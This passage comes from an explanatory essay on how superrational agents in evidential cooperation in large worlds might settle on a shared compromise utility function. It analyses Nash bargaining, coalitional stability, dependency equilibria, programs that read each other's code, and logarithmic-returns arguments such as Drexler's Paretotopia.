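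No other outcome that gives player 3 at least its default of 15 is stable either. To keep player 3 at 15, the other two must contribute at least 10, which leaves them a combined total of at most 12.67. They can produce 16 for themselves if they leave, and however they divide the 12.67, some way of leaving would make both better off. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. Player 3 gets 15 only if the other two fail to cooperate, which isn't a safe assumption in a world of superrational agents.

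Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists for additively separable utilities if any group that leaves is pessimistic about what outsiders will do. Outsiders may join any compromise that is Pareto optimal for its participants. The departing group assumes that each of its members will get from each outsider the least they would get under any such compromise. This excludes threats, because outsiders never do anything wasteful for the people they cooperate with.

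Treutlein proposes a new disagreement point based on the same pessimistic assumption, namely what each party could secure by acting alone. This is meant to give a stable bargaining solution without involving threats. In the example with the common goal, Player 3 must assume that the other two will pursue their common goal and do nothing for Player 3, so it can secure only its own 5. Players 1 and 2 must each assume that the other will pursue its private goal, so each can secure 5. The disagreement point is therefore (5, 5, 5).

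Now suppose players 1 and 2 put a share *c* of their effort into helping player 3 and the rest into their common goal. They get 8 − 2*c* each and player 3 gets 5 + 12*c*, so the product of gains is

(3 − 2*c*)² × 12*c*.

This is largest when *c* is one-half. The Nash outcome is (7, 7, 11), with weights of 3:3:1. Players 1 and 2 would still leave, because they can get 8 each. So the proposal doesn't secure stability in the example that motivated it. It also changes nothing in the earlier example, where the disagreement point stays at (3, 3, 3) and players 1 and 2 still leave for 5 each.

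The proposal fails because the instability in both examples comes from what two parties can secure together, while its disagreement point reflects only what each party can secure alone.

Treutlein also observes that if the disagreement point is in the core, the Nash outcome will be too. But no core outcome can be improved for everyone at once, so bargaining from one can change little. The agents would first have to choose among these stable outcomes, and there may be many. With the common goal, (8, 8, 5) and (8.5, 6, 7.5) are both stable on Treutlein's assumptions. In the second, player 1 spends half its effort on its private goal while player 2 works only for the common one. Swapping players 1 and 2 gives another stable outcome.

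### Coalitions as constraints

In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) set the disagreement point at what each individual gets without an agreement, and use what a coalition could get by leaving only to restrict which outcomes are acceptable. The solution is the acceptable outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point, which they derive from versions of Nash's axioms plus one new axiom. Coalitions thus have the same role as outside options in the strategic model of bargaining, where an option matters only if somebody would use it.

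To work out what a coalition can credibly threaten, Vohra and Ray assume that its members would divide their gains by the same bargaining solution. This makes threats weaker than in the core. In Treutlein's first example of instability, players 1 and 2 would agree on 5 each if they left, so their threat is (5, 5). An outcome is unacceptable only if *both* players would prefer (5, 5), so it is enough to give one of them at least 5.

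Maximising the product of gains over (3, 3, 3) under this constraint gives (5, 4, 3.67). Player 1 spends a third of its effort on its own goal, player 2 spends a third helping player 3, and both spend the rest on option 2. Player 2 would like to leave with player 1, but player 1 would gain nothing by leaving. Player 3 now benefits from the compromise, which it does not do in any core outcome.

But players 1 and 2 are in identical positions, so (4, 5, 3.67) is an equally good solution. The two solutions require different compromise utility functions, with weights of 10:2:3 and 2:10:3. Vohra and Ray allow for several solutions because the set of acceptable outcomes needn't be convex, even if the parties can randomise. Here the midpoint of the two solutions, (4.5, 4.5, 3.67), is unacceptable because players 1 and 2 would both rather leave.

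Agents who can't communicate have no obvious way to choose between these solutions. If player 1 does its part in the solution that favours player 1, and player 2 does its part in the one that favours player 2, the result is (4.33, 4.33, 3). Both do worse than if they had left together, and player 3 gains nothing. Here, agents can agree on the parties, the feasible set, the disagreement point, the coalition's threat and the bargaining solution, and still be left with more than one compromise utility function.

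Free-riding can cause a similar problem. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, three countries control pollution, and all of them benefit equally from each country's efforts. If the countries are identical and we choose convenient units, each gets these amounts:

| Who cooperates | Cooperating countries | Countries acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.46 each | – |
| Two | 2.89 each | 3.50 |
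| None | – | 2.67 each |

Any one country does slightly better by leaving if the other two keep cooperating, which they would want to do. To keep all three countries, the agreement would have to give each at least 3.50, but it can provide only 3.46 on average. Vohra and Ray therefore predict that two countries will cooperate and one will stay out, although cooperation among all three would be efficient. Any of the three could be the one that stays out.

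Superrational countries would avoid this outcome, because none of them can expect to be the only one to leave. Each compares 3.46 with 2.67 and stays. This reasoning protects a compromise from members who want to leave while the others stay, but not from players 1 and 2 in Treutlein's examples, who want to leave together. Correlation between their choices makes that easier.

### When adding parties doesn't help

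Gloor argued against including every value system because computing power is limited. Treutlein's examples show that adding a member can make existing members worse off even without that limit. In one example, adding player 3 to a compromise between players 1 and 2 lowers the utility of players 1 and 2 from 5 to 4.33 each.

The number of parties is also a poor argument for taking superrational cooperation seriously. If such cooperation works, one's decisions influence a vast number of agents, which might seem to justify attention even if it probably doesn't work. Gloor argues in the CLR post that having to give attention to more value systems in return offsets this wider influence.

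Gloor expects the result to look more like overlapping clusters than one agreement. Value systems A, B, C and D might benefit from one intervention, E, F, G and H from another, and A, F and H from a third. Some agents would also help value systems outside their clusters when unusually well placed to do so. An ideal compromise utility function could produce this pattern from a single set of weights, because agents in different positions would find different ways to raise the same weighted sum. If each cluster instead set its weights by bargaining only among its own members, A would belong to two compromises, which could require it to use the same resources in conflicting ways.

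## Whether the agents' own reasoning selects one compromise

So far, the compromise has changed with the bargaining solution, the list of parties and the disagreement point. This wouldn't matter if capable agents could work out which inputs to use and could count on the others to reach the same answer. The case for thinking they could runs as follows:

1. Sufficiently capable agents can all study the same mathematics, whatever they value and wherever they live.
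2. One way of setting the weights is better than the others by standards that don't depend on an agent's own values.
3. Capable agents discover it, and each knows that the others do.
4. If each agent's choice is good evidence about the others' choices, each does better by adopting the resulting compromise utility function than by looking after itself.
5. So they all adopt the same one.

Alexander (2018) comes close to this argument in *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay published on April Fools' Day and presented as speculation. He imagines that every universe eventually produces a superintelligence, which can predict from first principles what the others are like and trade with them by simulating them. Negotiating each favour separately would be inefficient, so they merge their values. For example, a paperclip maximiser with a 60% chance of winning a war against a thumbtack maximiser might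 agree that both should rewrite themselves to want a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Alexander extends this to all universes and concludes that "every sane superintelligence in the multiverse should join this pact".

Alexander is much less definite about the weights. The members could weight one another by strength, as in the 60–40 deal, or give weaker members more weight than their strength would earn them. He therefore argues for one pact but does not settle which compromise utility function it would maximise.

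A commenter on *acausal normalcy*, a post about norms that distant agents might share, goes further and takes ECL to imply "one optimal compromise morality", because anyone who deviates from it forgoes gains from trade. But efficiency only gives agents a reason to use the same weights. Alice and Bob waste nothing whether both give Bob a weight of 1.7 or both give him 2.1, so efficiency doesn't determine which weight they should choose.

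Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on Alexander's essay, questions the earlier premises. An AI that starts with causal decision theory may improve itself into a more sophisticated causal reasoner and never trade with agents it can't affect. Different starting points could therefore lead to different endpoints, however capable the AIs become. This limits who joins the pact, but it doesn't show that those who join would disagree.

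The second premise is the weakest. Hofstadter's letter-writers were in identical positions, so all sending C was better for each of them than all sending D. Alice and Bob's positions differ, and among the compromises that leave neither worse off, she would prefer his weight to be 1.58 and he would prefer 2.24. "Better" must therefore mean better by some impartial standard, and the usual standards all favour the Nash solution.

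### What the axioms leave open

Nash's axioms are promising because they don't involve offers, deadlines or patience. An agent that never meets another agent can still ask whether a rule should depend on the scale of anyone's utility function.

The axioms do conflict with others that some people find equally plausible, as the dispute over monotonicity showed. But even an agent that accepts independence of irrelevant alternatives needs a further axiom, anonymity, which requires the solution to ignore which party is which. Treutlein notes that without it, the remaining axioms allow any rule that raises each party's gain to its own positive power and multiplies the results. If Bob's gain has a power of 0.1 and Alice's 0.9, his weight is 1.66. Swapping the powers makes it 2.17. Other powers produce every weight strictly between 1.58 and 2.24, so without anonymity the axioms allow any weight that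 benefits both Alice and Bob.

Treutlein finds anonymity plausible but has the reservation that it ignores how much each party contributes to the joint result, which seems relevant to fairness. An agent that shared this reservation might give larger contributors a larger power, and would then have to decide how much larger.

### Imagined negotiations

If parties take turns making offers and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks end for good, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, as Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed. The reason is fairly simple. Let *q* be the probability that the talks survive a refusal. Party 1 proposes gains of (*x*₁, *x*₂), and party 2 proposes (*y*₁, *y*₂). Each offers the other just enough to prevent a refusal, so

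*y*₁ = *q* × *x*₁ and *x*₂ = *q* × *y*₂.

Therefore *x*₁ × *x*₂ and *y*₁ × *y*₂ both equal *q* × *x*₁ × *y*₂. The two proposals have the same product of gains, so they lie on either side of the outcome where that product is largest. As *q* approaches 1, both proposals converge to that outcome.

With a 10% risk of breakdown, Alice would propose (11.38, 3.81) and Bob would propose (11.24, 3.88). Both proposals have a Nash product of about 0.888, just below the maximum of 0.890 at the Nash outcome.

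This derivation assumes that both parties face the same pressure to settle. Suppose instead that refusing delays agreement, and that the gains from agreement lose value over time at different rates for the two parties. Bob's weight approaches 1.82 if the gains lose value half as fast for Alice as for Bob, and 2.03 if they lose value half as fast for Bob as for Alice. Agents in causally disconnected places don't wait for each other's replies, so they would have to decide how patient to imagine everyone is. Assuming equal patience is natural, but it assumes much the same equal treatment as the anonymity axiom.

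The number of parties also matters. Suppose three parties must all accept a division of 10 units, and each round of delay reduces the value of a share by less than half. Any division can then be an equilibrium. If someone proposes a different one, at least one of the other two parties would get no more than 5. That party refuses because everyone expects it to receive all 10 in the next round, which is worth more than 5 now, so the proposer gains nothing. Adding the assumption that the parties' behaviour never depends on earlier offers restores uniqueness. ECL involves far more than two parties, so the two-party result gives limited support for a unique compromise in ECL.

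Treutlein acknowledges that these models cover only causal bargaining and hopes that a theory of acausal bargaining would give similar results. The agents could all simulate the same negotiation, but they would first have to agree on who speaks when and what an agent loses by refusing.

### Bargaining over the bargaining solution

Agents who disagree about the rule could try to bargain about that too. In 1986, the economist Eric van Damme studied one such procedure, in which two parties each name a bargaining solution. If the two solutions give different outcomes, the parties remove every outcome that gives someone more than their own solution awarded them. They then apply the same two solutions to the remaining outcomes, and repeat until the results agree.

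In the earlier problem of dividing 10 units, where party 2 can have at most 5, party 1 favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives it 6.67, and party 2 favours the Nash solution, which gives each party 5. After the first round, party 1 can get no more than 6.67, which lowers its ideal and reduces its share under its own solution to 5.71. In later rounds its share falls to 5.33, then 5.16, and approaches 5. The Nash solution remains (5, 5) because the cuts remove only outcomes other than (5, 5). Because the Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, a party that insists on it doesn't lose ground from such cuts.

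A different way of resolving disagreements removes this advantage. Suppose each party is guaranteed the lower of the two shares proposed for it, and the parties bargain over the rest. The guarantees are 5 for party 1 and 3.33 for party 2, which leaves 1.67 units. The Nash solution then splits the remainder equally, as does the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if we count only outcomes that respect the guarantees. Both give (5.83, 4.17), which is neither party's original proposal.

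Each agent can carry out either procedure alone, without exchanging offers. But they must choose the same one, and an agent that does better under the second has no obvious reason to accept the first. If they bargained over which procedure to use, they would also need to agree on a procedure for that bargaining.

### The Nash solution as a focal point

The agents might only need a rule that stands out, rather than a proof that one rule is best. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution stands out because it is simple to state and can be derived from several sets of axioms and several models of negotiation. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has fewer such derivations, and its axioms look more contrived with many parties. Treutlein also argues that reasoners elsewhere are more likely to think of solutions that economists on Earth have already found.

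As a rough measure of support, Treutlein compared Google Scholar searches for the two solutions and consistently found more than ten times as many papers for Nash's. Treutlein admits that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first. This is a serious weakness, because the papers all come from one civilisation whose economists read one another, which makes them closer to one observation than to thousands. Treutlein argues more convincingly that multiplying the gains is such a simple idea that many civilisations would probably think of it early.

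Adding utilities is simpler than multiplying them, so simplicity alone doesn't favour a product. The argument for a product also needs scale invariance, which rules out a plain sum, and individual rationality, which may rule out a normalised sum. An agent that cares less about either condition may find a different rule more obvious.

The people who have thought most about this question disagree. Oesterheld favours normalising by variance, Treutlein favours the Nash solution, Gloor suggests adjusting the weights until everyone gains about equally, and Armstrong proposed a rule of his own. They share a language and much of the same literature, so they should find it easier to converge than agents in different galaxies would. Their disagreement may fade with more work, but new proposals also keep arriving, so the compromise that stands out to an agent may depend on when it stops looking. Treutlein,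 for example, did most of the research for his paper in 2018 and points out that it doesn't cover later ideas such as the ROSE value.

A focal point still helps an agent that has to guess, because the agent will do better with the Nash solution than with a rule nobody else has heard of. This gives it a reason to choose the Nash solution, but doesn't establish the third premise, that each agent *knows* what the others will choose.

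### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

In Alexander's second way of setting the weights, agents choose as if they didn't know which of them they were, which avoids the conflict between Alice and Bob. He reaches this idea through a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin and asks you for $5 because it landed heads. If it had landed tails, he would have given you $1 million, but only if he had predicted that you would pay after heads. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss you would want to be someone who pays, and the designer of an AI would want it to pay too.

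The coin could stand for whatever made one agent strong and another weak. A strong agent might then help a weak one because it would have wanted the same had their positions been reversed. Alexander mentions two complications that this argument leaves out: the weak party may be unable to predict what the strong one would have done, and the two may never have resolved to help each other before learning their positions.

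If every agent chose from the same original position, they would all face the same problem and could maximise the same average. This may be the best way to get a single answer, but like the earlier proposals for agreeing in advance, it requires the agents to have the same probabilities and a common scale of utility.

The agents must also agree on what to treat as unknown behind the veil of ignorance, and Issawiki argues that this is harder than Alexander suggests. It contrasts Wei Dai, who concludes from such reasoning that one might care less about the vast value at stake in the long-term future, with Holden Karnofsky, who uses it to give more weight to worldviews focused on the long term because other people neglect them. The page also discusses superintelligences that never had a chance of being strong, for instance because their values include conserving resources. It isn't clear whether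 they should count equally in an imagined lottery over who ends up strong.

A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects more generally that choosing policies updatelessly doesn't help establish coordination between agents who have never thought about each other. The commenter thinks it is the best way to exploit coordination that already exists, such as between one agent's copies in different situations. On this view, Alice can use the veil to decide how to treat possible versions of herself, but she needs another reason to regard Bob as one of them.

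### Dependency equilibria

The convergence argument might still succeed if only one compromise were consistent with what superrational agents believe about each other. To test this, we need an equilibrium concept in which an agent's choice can be evidence about other agents' choices.

Treutlein uses the *dependency equilibrium*, due to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It starts with a joint probability distribution *s* over everyone's actions, which all the agents share as their belief. Agent *i* evaluates an action *a* by its conditional expected utility,

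Σ *s*(*b* | *a*) × *u*ᵢ(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over every combination *b* of actions that the others might take. In a dependency equilibrium, every action with a positive probability has the highest conditional expected utility available to the agent.

In the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, suppose both players are 99.9% confident that both will cooperate. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, both defect. A player who cooperates then expects 2, and one who defects expects 1. As the probability of mutual defection shrinks towards zero, these expectations stay the same, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in the limit. (The definition uses a limit because *s*(*b* | *a*) is undefined if *a* has no chance of occurring.)

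This requirement does exclude some compromises. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is equally likely to be either of two types, and players of the same type act alike. A cooperative player produces 2 units for each type, while a selfish one produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. With two players, universal cooperation gives each an expected 4, which is less than the 4.5 that a selfish player expects even if the other type is never cooperative. Cooperation therefore can't be a dependency equilibrium. With ten players, universal cooperation gives each 20, universal selfishness gives each 16.5, and cooperation becomes possible. (Treutlein's printed figures, 22 and 18, fit eleven players.)

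### Why many compromises pass the test

Once cooperation is possible, the requirement excludes very little. Spohn proved that in two-player games, any outcome at least as good for both players as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extends this result to many players, uncertainty about types and continuous choices. Economists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that was well known before anyone published it.

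The proof constructs a suitable set of beliefs:

1. Choose a target outcome that gives every agent at least as much as it gets in some Nash equilibrium.
2. Suppose the agents are almost certain that everyone will do their part in the target. In the unlikely remaining case, everyone plays the Nash equilibrium.
3. An agent that departs from its part then has to conclude that it is in the unlikely case, so it expects the others to play the Nash equilibrium.
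4. By the definition of a Nash equilibrium, the most it can get there is its equilibrium utility, which is no more than the target gives it. It therefore does best by keeping to its part.
5. Let the probability of the unlikely case shrink to zero, and the target becomes certain.

(If the Nash equilibrium never uses some action, the proof gives that action a tiny probability of its own, so that agents still have beliefs about what would follow from it.)

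For Alice and Bob, the Nash bargaining solution is a dependency equilibrium because it leaves both better off than the self-interested equilibrium. But every other compromise that leaves neither worse off is also a dependency equilibrium, including wasteful ones inside the Pareto frontier. They could both be certain that they will use a weight of 1.7, with an outcome of (12.11, 3.40), and that any other choice would mean the compromise had collapsed. They could believe the same about a weight of 2.1, with an outcome of (10.59, 4.20).

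The requirement doesn't settle the disagreement point either. The proof also works if the unlikely case involves threats, provided the target gives each agent at least as much as it would get from its best reply to the others' threats. In Treutlein's example with the option to attack, player 1 can get at most −3 if player 2 attacks, and player 2 can get at most 3 if player 1 refuses to help. The Nash solution gave (4, 4) with the equilibrium as the disagreement point and (2.5, 4.75) with the threat point. Both outcomes give each player more than these limits, so both are dependency equilibria.

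Player 1 could help every time while player 2 attacks a quarter of the time and otherwise does nothing. The payoffs are (−4, 2) when player 2 attacks and (2, 5) when it does nothing. They average (0.5, 4.25), so this outcome also passes. Both players' beliefs would be consistent, though nobody would recommend this outcome as a compromise.

By contrast, Treutlein proves that if the agents' actions are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria. For Alice and Bob, the only such equilibrium is the self-interested outcome. They can therefore compromise only if their actions are correlated, and correlation makes many different compromises possible.

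Treutlein concludes that dependency equilibria alone can't narrow down what the agents should expect of each other. The concept already favours the convergence argument by assuming that all agents share one belief about everyone's behaviour. Treutlein considers this assumption too strong unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation produces the shared belief.

### What using a particular weight is evidence for

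One could object that many of these beliefs are unreasonable, such as Alice's belief that Bob would give up on compromise altogether if she used 1.8 instead of 1.9. It seems more natural for her to expect him to make a similar change, and expectations like this might pick out a single weight.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. If Alice thinks Bob will copy whatever weight she uses, she should give his goals no weight and expect him to give them none either, for an outcome of (15, 0). Bob could use the same reasoning to expect (0, 7.63), but they can't both be right.

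A better description of the similarity is that if Alice favours herself a little, Bob probably favours himself a little too. Suppose they start from a shared weight of *t* on Bob's goals. She considers lowering hers to *t* − *e* and expects him to raise his to *t* + *e*. Each spends half the square of their own weight on Bob's goals, so her utility would be

15 − (*t* − *e*)²/2 − (*t* + *e*)²/2 = 15 − *t*² − *e*².

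She would lose *e*² by favouring herself. Bob's utility would still be (*t* − *e*) + (*t* + *e*) = 2*t*, so he would gain nothing by favouring himself.

This is a good argument for sticking to a shared weight. But it applies equally well at every *t*, so it doesn't help Alice and Bob choose which weight to use.

### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can sometimes inspect each other, which removes much of the guesswork about how similar they are. DiGiovanni and Clifton review this work in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). The best-known example is Moshe Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the other program's source code matches its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by submitting something else.

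Such a program defects against any opponent whose code differs by even one character, including one that would have cooperated. Civilisations that develop software independently won't produce identical text, so exact matching is of little use to them. Oesterheld proposed a more robust approach, in which programs respond to what their opponents do and not to how their code is written. One such program cooperates outright with a small probability *e*, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If two of these programs meet, their probabilities of cooperating, *p* and *r*, must satisfy

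*p* = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *r* and *r* = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *p*.

The only solution is *p* = *r* = 1, so both cooperate with certainty. Without the small amount of unconditional behaviour (*e* = 0), the equations would only require *p* = *r*, so the outcome would not be unique, and the simulations would never end.

We can apply the same idea to compromise weights. Suppose Alice's program sets Bob's weight to 1% of her own suggestion plus 99% of the weight his program uses, and his program combines his suggestion with her program's weight in the same proportions. If she suggests 1.7 and he suggests 2.1, the equations have exactly one solution, in which both programs use a weight very close to 1.9. This looks like the uniqueness that the convergence argument depends on.

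But the result depends on the programs. If Alice changes her suggestion to 1.6, both weights settle near 1.85 and she gets about 11.58 instead of 11.39. Bob would do better by raising his suggestion. Mathematics determines what two given programs will do together, but the agents still have to choose the programs, and a folk theorem applies to that choice too. Programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what they could secure against punishment, provided each program does its part in that outcome and punishes any opponent that isn't set up to do the same. For Alice and Bob, that again covers every weight from 1.58 to 2.24.

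### Private information

ECL agents don't know each other's values or circumstances, and one might expect this to reduce the number of possible agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton study games in which players have private information and choose devices that act for them. Each device's actions can depend on the other devices, as can its decision whether to reveal its owner's private information.

In one of their examples, country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn the location of country 2's weak point, which country 1 could then attack. Even a strong country 2 may therefore refuse inspection. If country 1 thinks country 2 is sufficiently unlikely to be strong, it offers too little, and they fight a war both would have preferred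 to avoid.

A conditional device solves this problem. Country 2 reveals its strength only if country 1's device commits country 1 to a fair division and no surprise attack. Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war with a probability of 70%, and each side would lose a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 of that value to country 2 and 0.2 to country 1, so any division that gives country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good as war for both.

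The devices can support all of these divisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that are feasible and give each player, knowing only their own type, at least what they could expect if the others tried to punish them. This minimum can be lower than what the player would get with no compromise, because the others may be able to do something worse than ignore them. Françoise Forges's earlier theorem, for devices that can't verify private information, covered only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying about their type. Conditional disclosure removes that restriction, so it allows more efficient outcomes and gives the players more equilibria to choose from.

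These theorems rely on devices that recognise one another exactly, as Tennenholtz's program does. DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's approach to construct programs that don't need exact recognition. No player can gain more than a small amount by switching from these programs to another. ECL agents can't inspect each other. If better information about each other made it easier to choose a compromise, agents with near-perfect transparency should find it easiest, but even they face a range of equilibria.

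### Policies that change what others expect

Transparency can also encourage agents to be stubborn. Suppose Alice commits to accepting a weight of at most 1.6 on Bob's goals, and to pursuing only her own goals if he refuses. If Bob predicts this and treats it as fixed, he should agree, because he gets 3.20 instead of 3.16, while Alice gets 12.44. But Bob could commit to accepting no weight below 2.2. If Alice treated his commitment as fixed, she would agree, because she would get 10.16 instead of 10. If both make these commitments, they reach no compromise.

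A superrational Alice should take her own stubbornness as evidence that Bob is stubborn too. She then expects to get 10, which gives her a reason to be more flexible. How flexible she should be depends on how she thinks Bob's policy responds to hers, and Bob is trying to work out the same thing about her. The same circularity made Treutlein doubt that ECL and acausal trade can be cleanly separated.

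Treutlein doesn't claim to have solved this problem, which involves open questions about how to assign probabilities to the results of one's own reasoning. Treutlein thinks people still need some beliefs about distant agents in the meantime. Max Daniel, who commented on an earlier draft of Treutlein's paper, thought that writing on ECL had underemphasised the problem. He connected it to his doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

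## How far the compromise moves when the inputs change

If reasoning alone doesn't lead all agents to the same inputs, some of them will compute different compromise utility functions. The size of the difference depends on whether it is measured in weights, actions or payoffs. Moving from the acceptable compromise that is best for Alice to the one that is best for Bob raises Bob's relative weight by 41%, from 1.58 to 2.24, and doubles the amount each of them spends on Bob's goals, from 1.25 to 2.5 units. Alice's utility falls by 20%, from 12.5 to 10, while Bob's rises by 41%, from 3.16 to 4.47. As a share of the gains from cooperation, the difference is as large as it could be, because at each end one party gets all the gains and the other gets none.

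These measures don't always change together. At a corner of the frontier, the weights can change without affecting the payoffs, while the reverse can happen along a straight stretch. And if extra resources add very little utility, agents can redirect much of their resources without much effect on anyone's payoff.

### Small errors and larger changes

The Nash solution is continuous in the feasible set and the disagreement point, a result that Treutlein takes from Lensberg. A small enough error about either has only a small effect on the outcome. Suppose an agent thinks Alice would get 10.1 without a compromise, when she would actually get 10. The agent's weight for Bob falls from 1.921 to 1.909, and the outcome moves from (11.31, 3.84) to (11.35, 3.82). Alice's utility changes by less than half the error.

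This guarantee covers the outcome, but an agent that acts on a slightly inaccurate weight can still end up far from it. In Aumann's example with a corner at (4, 2), party 2's weight was exactly 2. If an agent uses 2.01 instead, it will choose (0, 4), where party 1 gets nothing. An agent can avoid this problem by aiming for the Nash outcome directly.

Continuity also doesn't limit how far the compromise moves when the bargaining solution changes. It concerns one rule's results on two similar problems, but agents with different rules can disagree about the same problem. For example, with the frontier from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), party 2's weight is 1.43 under the Nash solution and 3.33 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and measuring the frontier more precisely wouldn't bring the two weights closer together.

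Adding a member can make the compromise jump too, even if the new member has almost no weight. In Treutlein's example with a common goal, players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by cooperating without player 3, who would get 15 if nobody cooperated. Suppose they include player 3 and use the weighted Nash solution, which raises each gain to an exponent, with player 3's exponent close to zero. Player 3's gain then has almost no effect on the product, but individual rationality still requires that player 3 get at least 15. That leaves players 1 and 2 with about 6.33 each, however small the exponent is.

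### What individual rationality guarantees

A shared weight of *t* gives Alice 15 − *t*² and Bob 2*t*, so both do at least as well as they would without a compromise only if *t* lies between √2.5 (about 1.58) and √5 (about 2.24). These limits apply to every individually rational rule, whatever its other axioms.

The limits on the weights depend on the disagreement point. If agents measure gains from a deadlock in which both get 0, every weight is allowed, including weights that leave Alice or Bob worse off than acting alone. If they agree on the self-interested outcome as the fallback, the limits give them a good deal of protection, even when they use different weights within the range.

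Suppose Alice acts on a weight of 1.58 and Bob on 2.24, so that each uses the acceptable weight that is best for them. Alice spends 1.25 units on Bob's goals and Bob spends 2.5 on hers, so Alice gets a utility of 11.25 and Bob gets 3.82. Bob could have had 3.87 without any loss to Alice, but the difference is only about 1.4% of his utility. Both do much better than without a compromise, and each is within 0.06 units of the Nash outcome.

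Neither Alice nor Bob can end up below the disagreement point, whichever weights from the range they each use. Alice does worst when both use the highest weight on Bob's goals, and she still gets 10. Bob does worst when both use the lowest, and he still gets 3.16. The same reasoning applies to any two parties whose contributions add up, unless their frontiers have flat stretches like those in Treutlein's example of mismatched contributions.

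Small mismatches between the agents' weights waste little on a smooth frontier. At the best division for a given set of weights, shifting a few resources towards Alice's goals adds about as much to the weighted sum as it takes away. A small difference in weights therefore moves few resources and loses little per unit moved. Doubling the difference doubles both, so the waste is four times as large. Weights of 1.9 and 2.1 waste 0.01 units of Alice's utility compared with a shared weight of 2, and weights of 1.8 and 2.2 waste 0.04.

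The waste per agent doesn't grow with the number of agents. If many agents had the same opportunities as Alice and Bob, each would waste on average half the variance of the weights used across the group. With weights spread evenly between 1.58 and 2.24, that comes to about 0.018 units each. The waste would be larger on a flatter frontier, where the same difference in weights makes agents redirect more of their resources.

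### When the other type seems less likely

Another input is how common an agent thinks the other types are. Treutlein studies this in a very large population with two types of equal prior probability. Each agent thinks that any other agent shares its type with probability *p* and belongs to the other type with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The situation is symmetrical, so the Nash solution gives both types' expected utilities the same weight. Only the beliefs and the returns to resources vary.

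In the first model, utility is the square root of the resources spent on a type's values. Compared with what a type would get if everyone looked after themselves, the compromise raises its expected utility by a proportion of

√(1 + (*q*/*p*)²) − 1.

When *q* is small, this is close to half of *q*², so halving the belief in the other type reduces the gain to about a quarter of its size. Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". An agent expects half as many others to be of the type that could help it, and each of those helps about half as much because they are equally doubtful about meeting agents of the first agent's type.

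In the second model, utility is the logarithm of resources. Each agent gives the other type a share *q* of its resources if that share is at least one unit. (Treutlein prints the condition as *p* ≤ 1/*r*, where *r* is an agent's total resources, apparently a mistake for *q* ≥ 1/*r*.) Halving *q* still halves both the expected number of helpers and the resources each one gives. But when resources are plentiful, halving a gift barely reduces its logarithm, so the smaller gifts have little effect on utility.

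| Belief in the other type (*q*) | Share of resources given, square root | Gain, square root | Share of resources given, logarithm | Gain, logarithm, 100 units | Gain, logarithm, 10⁹ units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

An agent with square-root returns that thinks only one in ten others belongs to the other type has little reason to adopt the compromise. With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources, an agent with the same belief still gains over 9%. However, the percentages in the last two columns depend on the model's choice to set utility to 0 at one unit of resources. A different zero point would change them without changing anyone's preferences.

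### Drexler's Paretotopia

Logarithmic returns also make the exact division less important. Suppose two parties divide 10⁹ units and one gets 40% instead of 50%. That party loses a hundred million units, and its weight relative to the other's falls by a third, from 1 to 0.67. But its utility falls only about 1%, from 20.03 to 19.81. With linear returns, its utility would fall by 20%.

Disagreement about the division lowers utility even less. If two agents control 10⁹ units each and both keep 60% for their own values, each gets a utility of 40.02. If both divided their resources equally, each would get 40.06, which is 0.1% more.

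Treutlein connects the logarithmic model to Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretotopia". In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. His 2024 article of the same title compares this with an expansion of 50%. Suppose two actors each start with half of all resources and have logarithmic utility. If the total grows by half and they split it equally, each gains 0.41 in utility. An actor that takes 90% gains 0.99, more than twice as much, and the other ends up with less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each a gain of 6.9. Taking 90% raises this only to 7.5, and even the actor left with 10% gains 5.3. An actor that risks a conflict to get the larger share could therefore lose much more than it could gain.

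The argument assumes that utility is roughly logarithmic and that people foresee the whole expansion and decide about it in a single step. If growth arrived 50% at a time and the actors bargained again at each stage, they would keep facing the first case, where they gain a lot by grabbing more for themselves. Drexler acknowledges that a series of small decisions differs from one decision about a transformative change. He also accepts that a desire for status can limit how far goals align, and that a desire for power over others remains a problem. The argument also requires that actors with fewer resources can stay secure, which Drexler thinks is possible but does not argue in detail.

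Logarithmic utility may describe people who want a comfortable life better than it describes the agents most likely to care about distant worlds. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values the billionth as much as the first. Its returns diminish only if paperclips get harder to make, so it could lose a great deal from a smaller share. Even where Drexler's assumptions hold, abundance only reduces what the agents lose by using different weights, and doesn't determine which weights they should use.

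### Agents that refuse to be exploited

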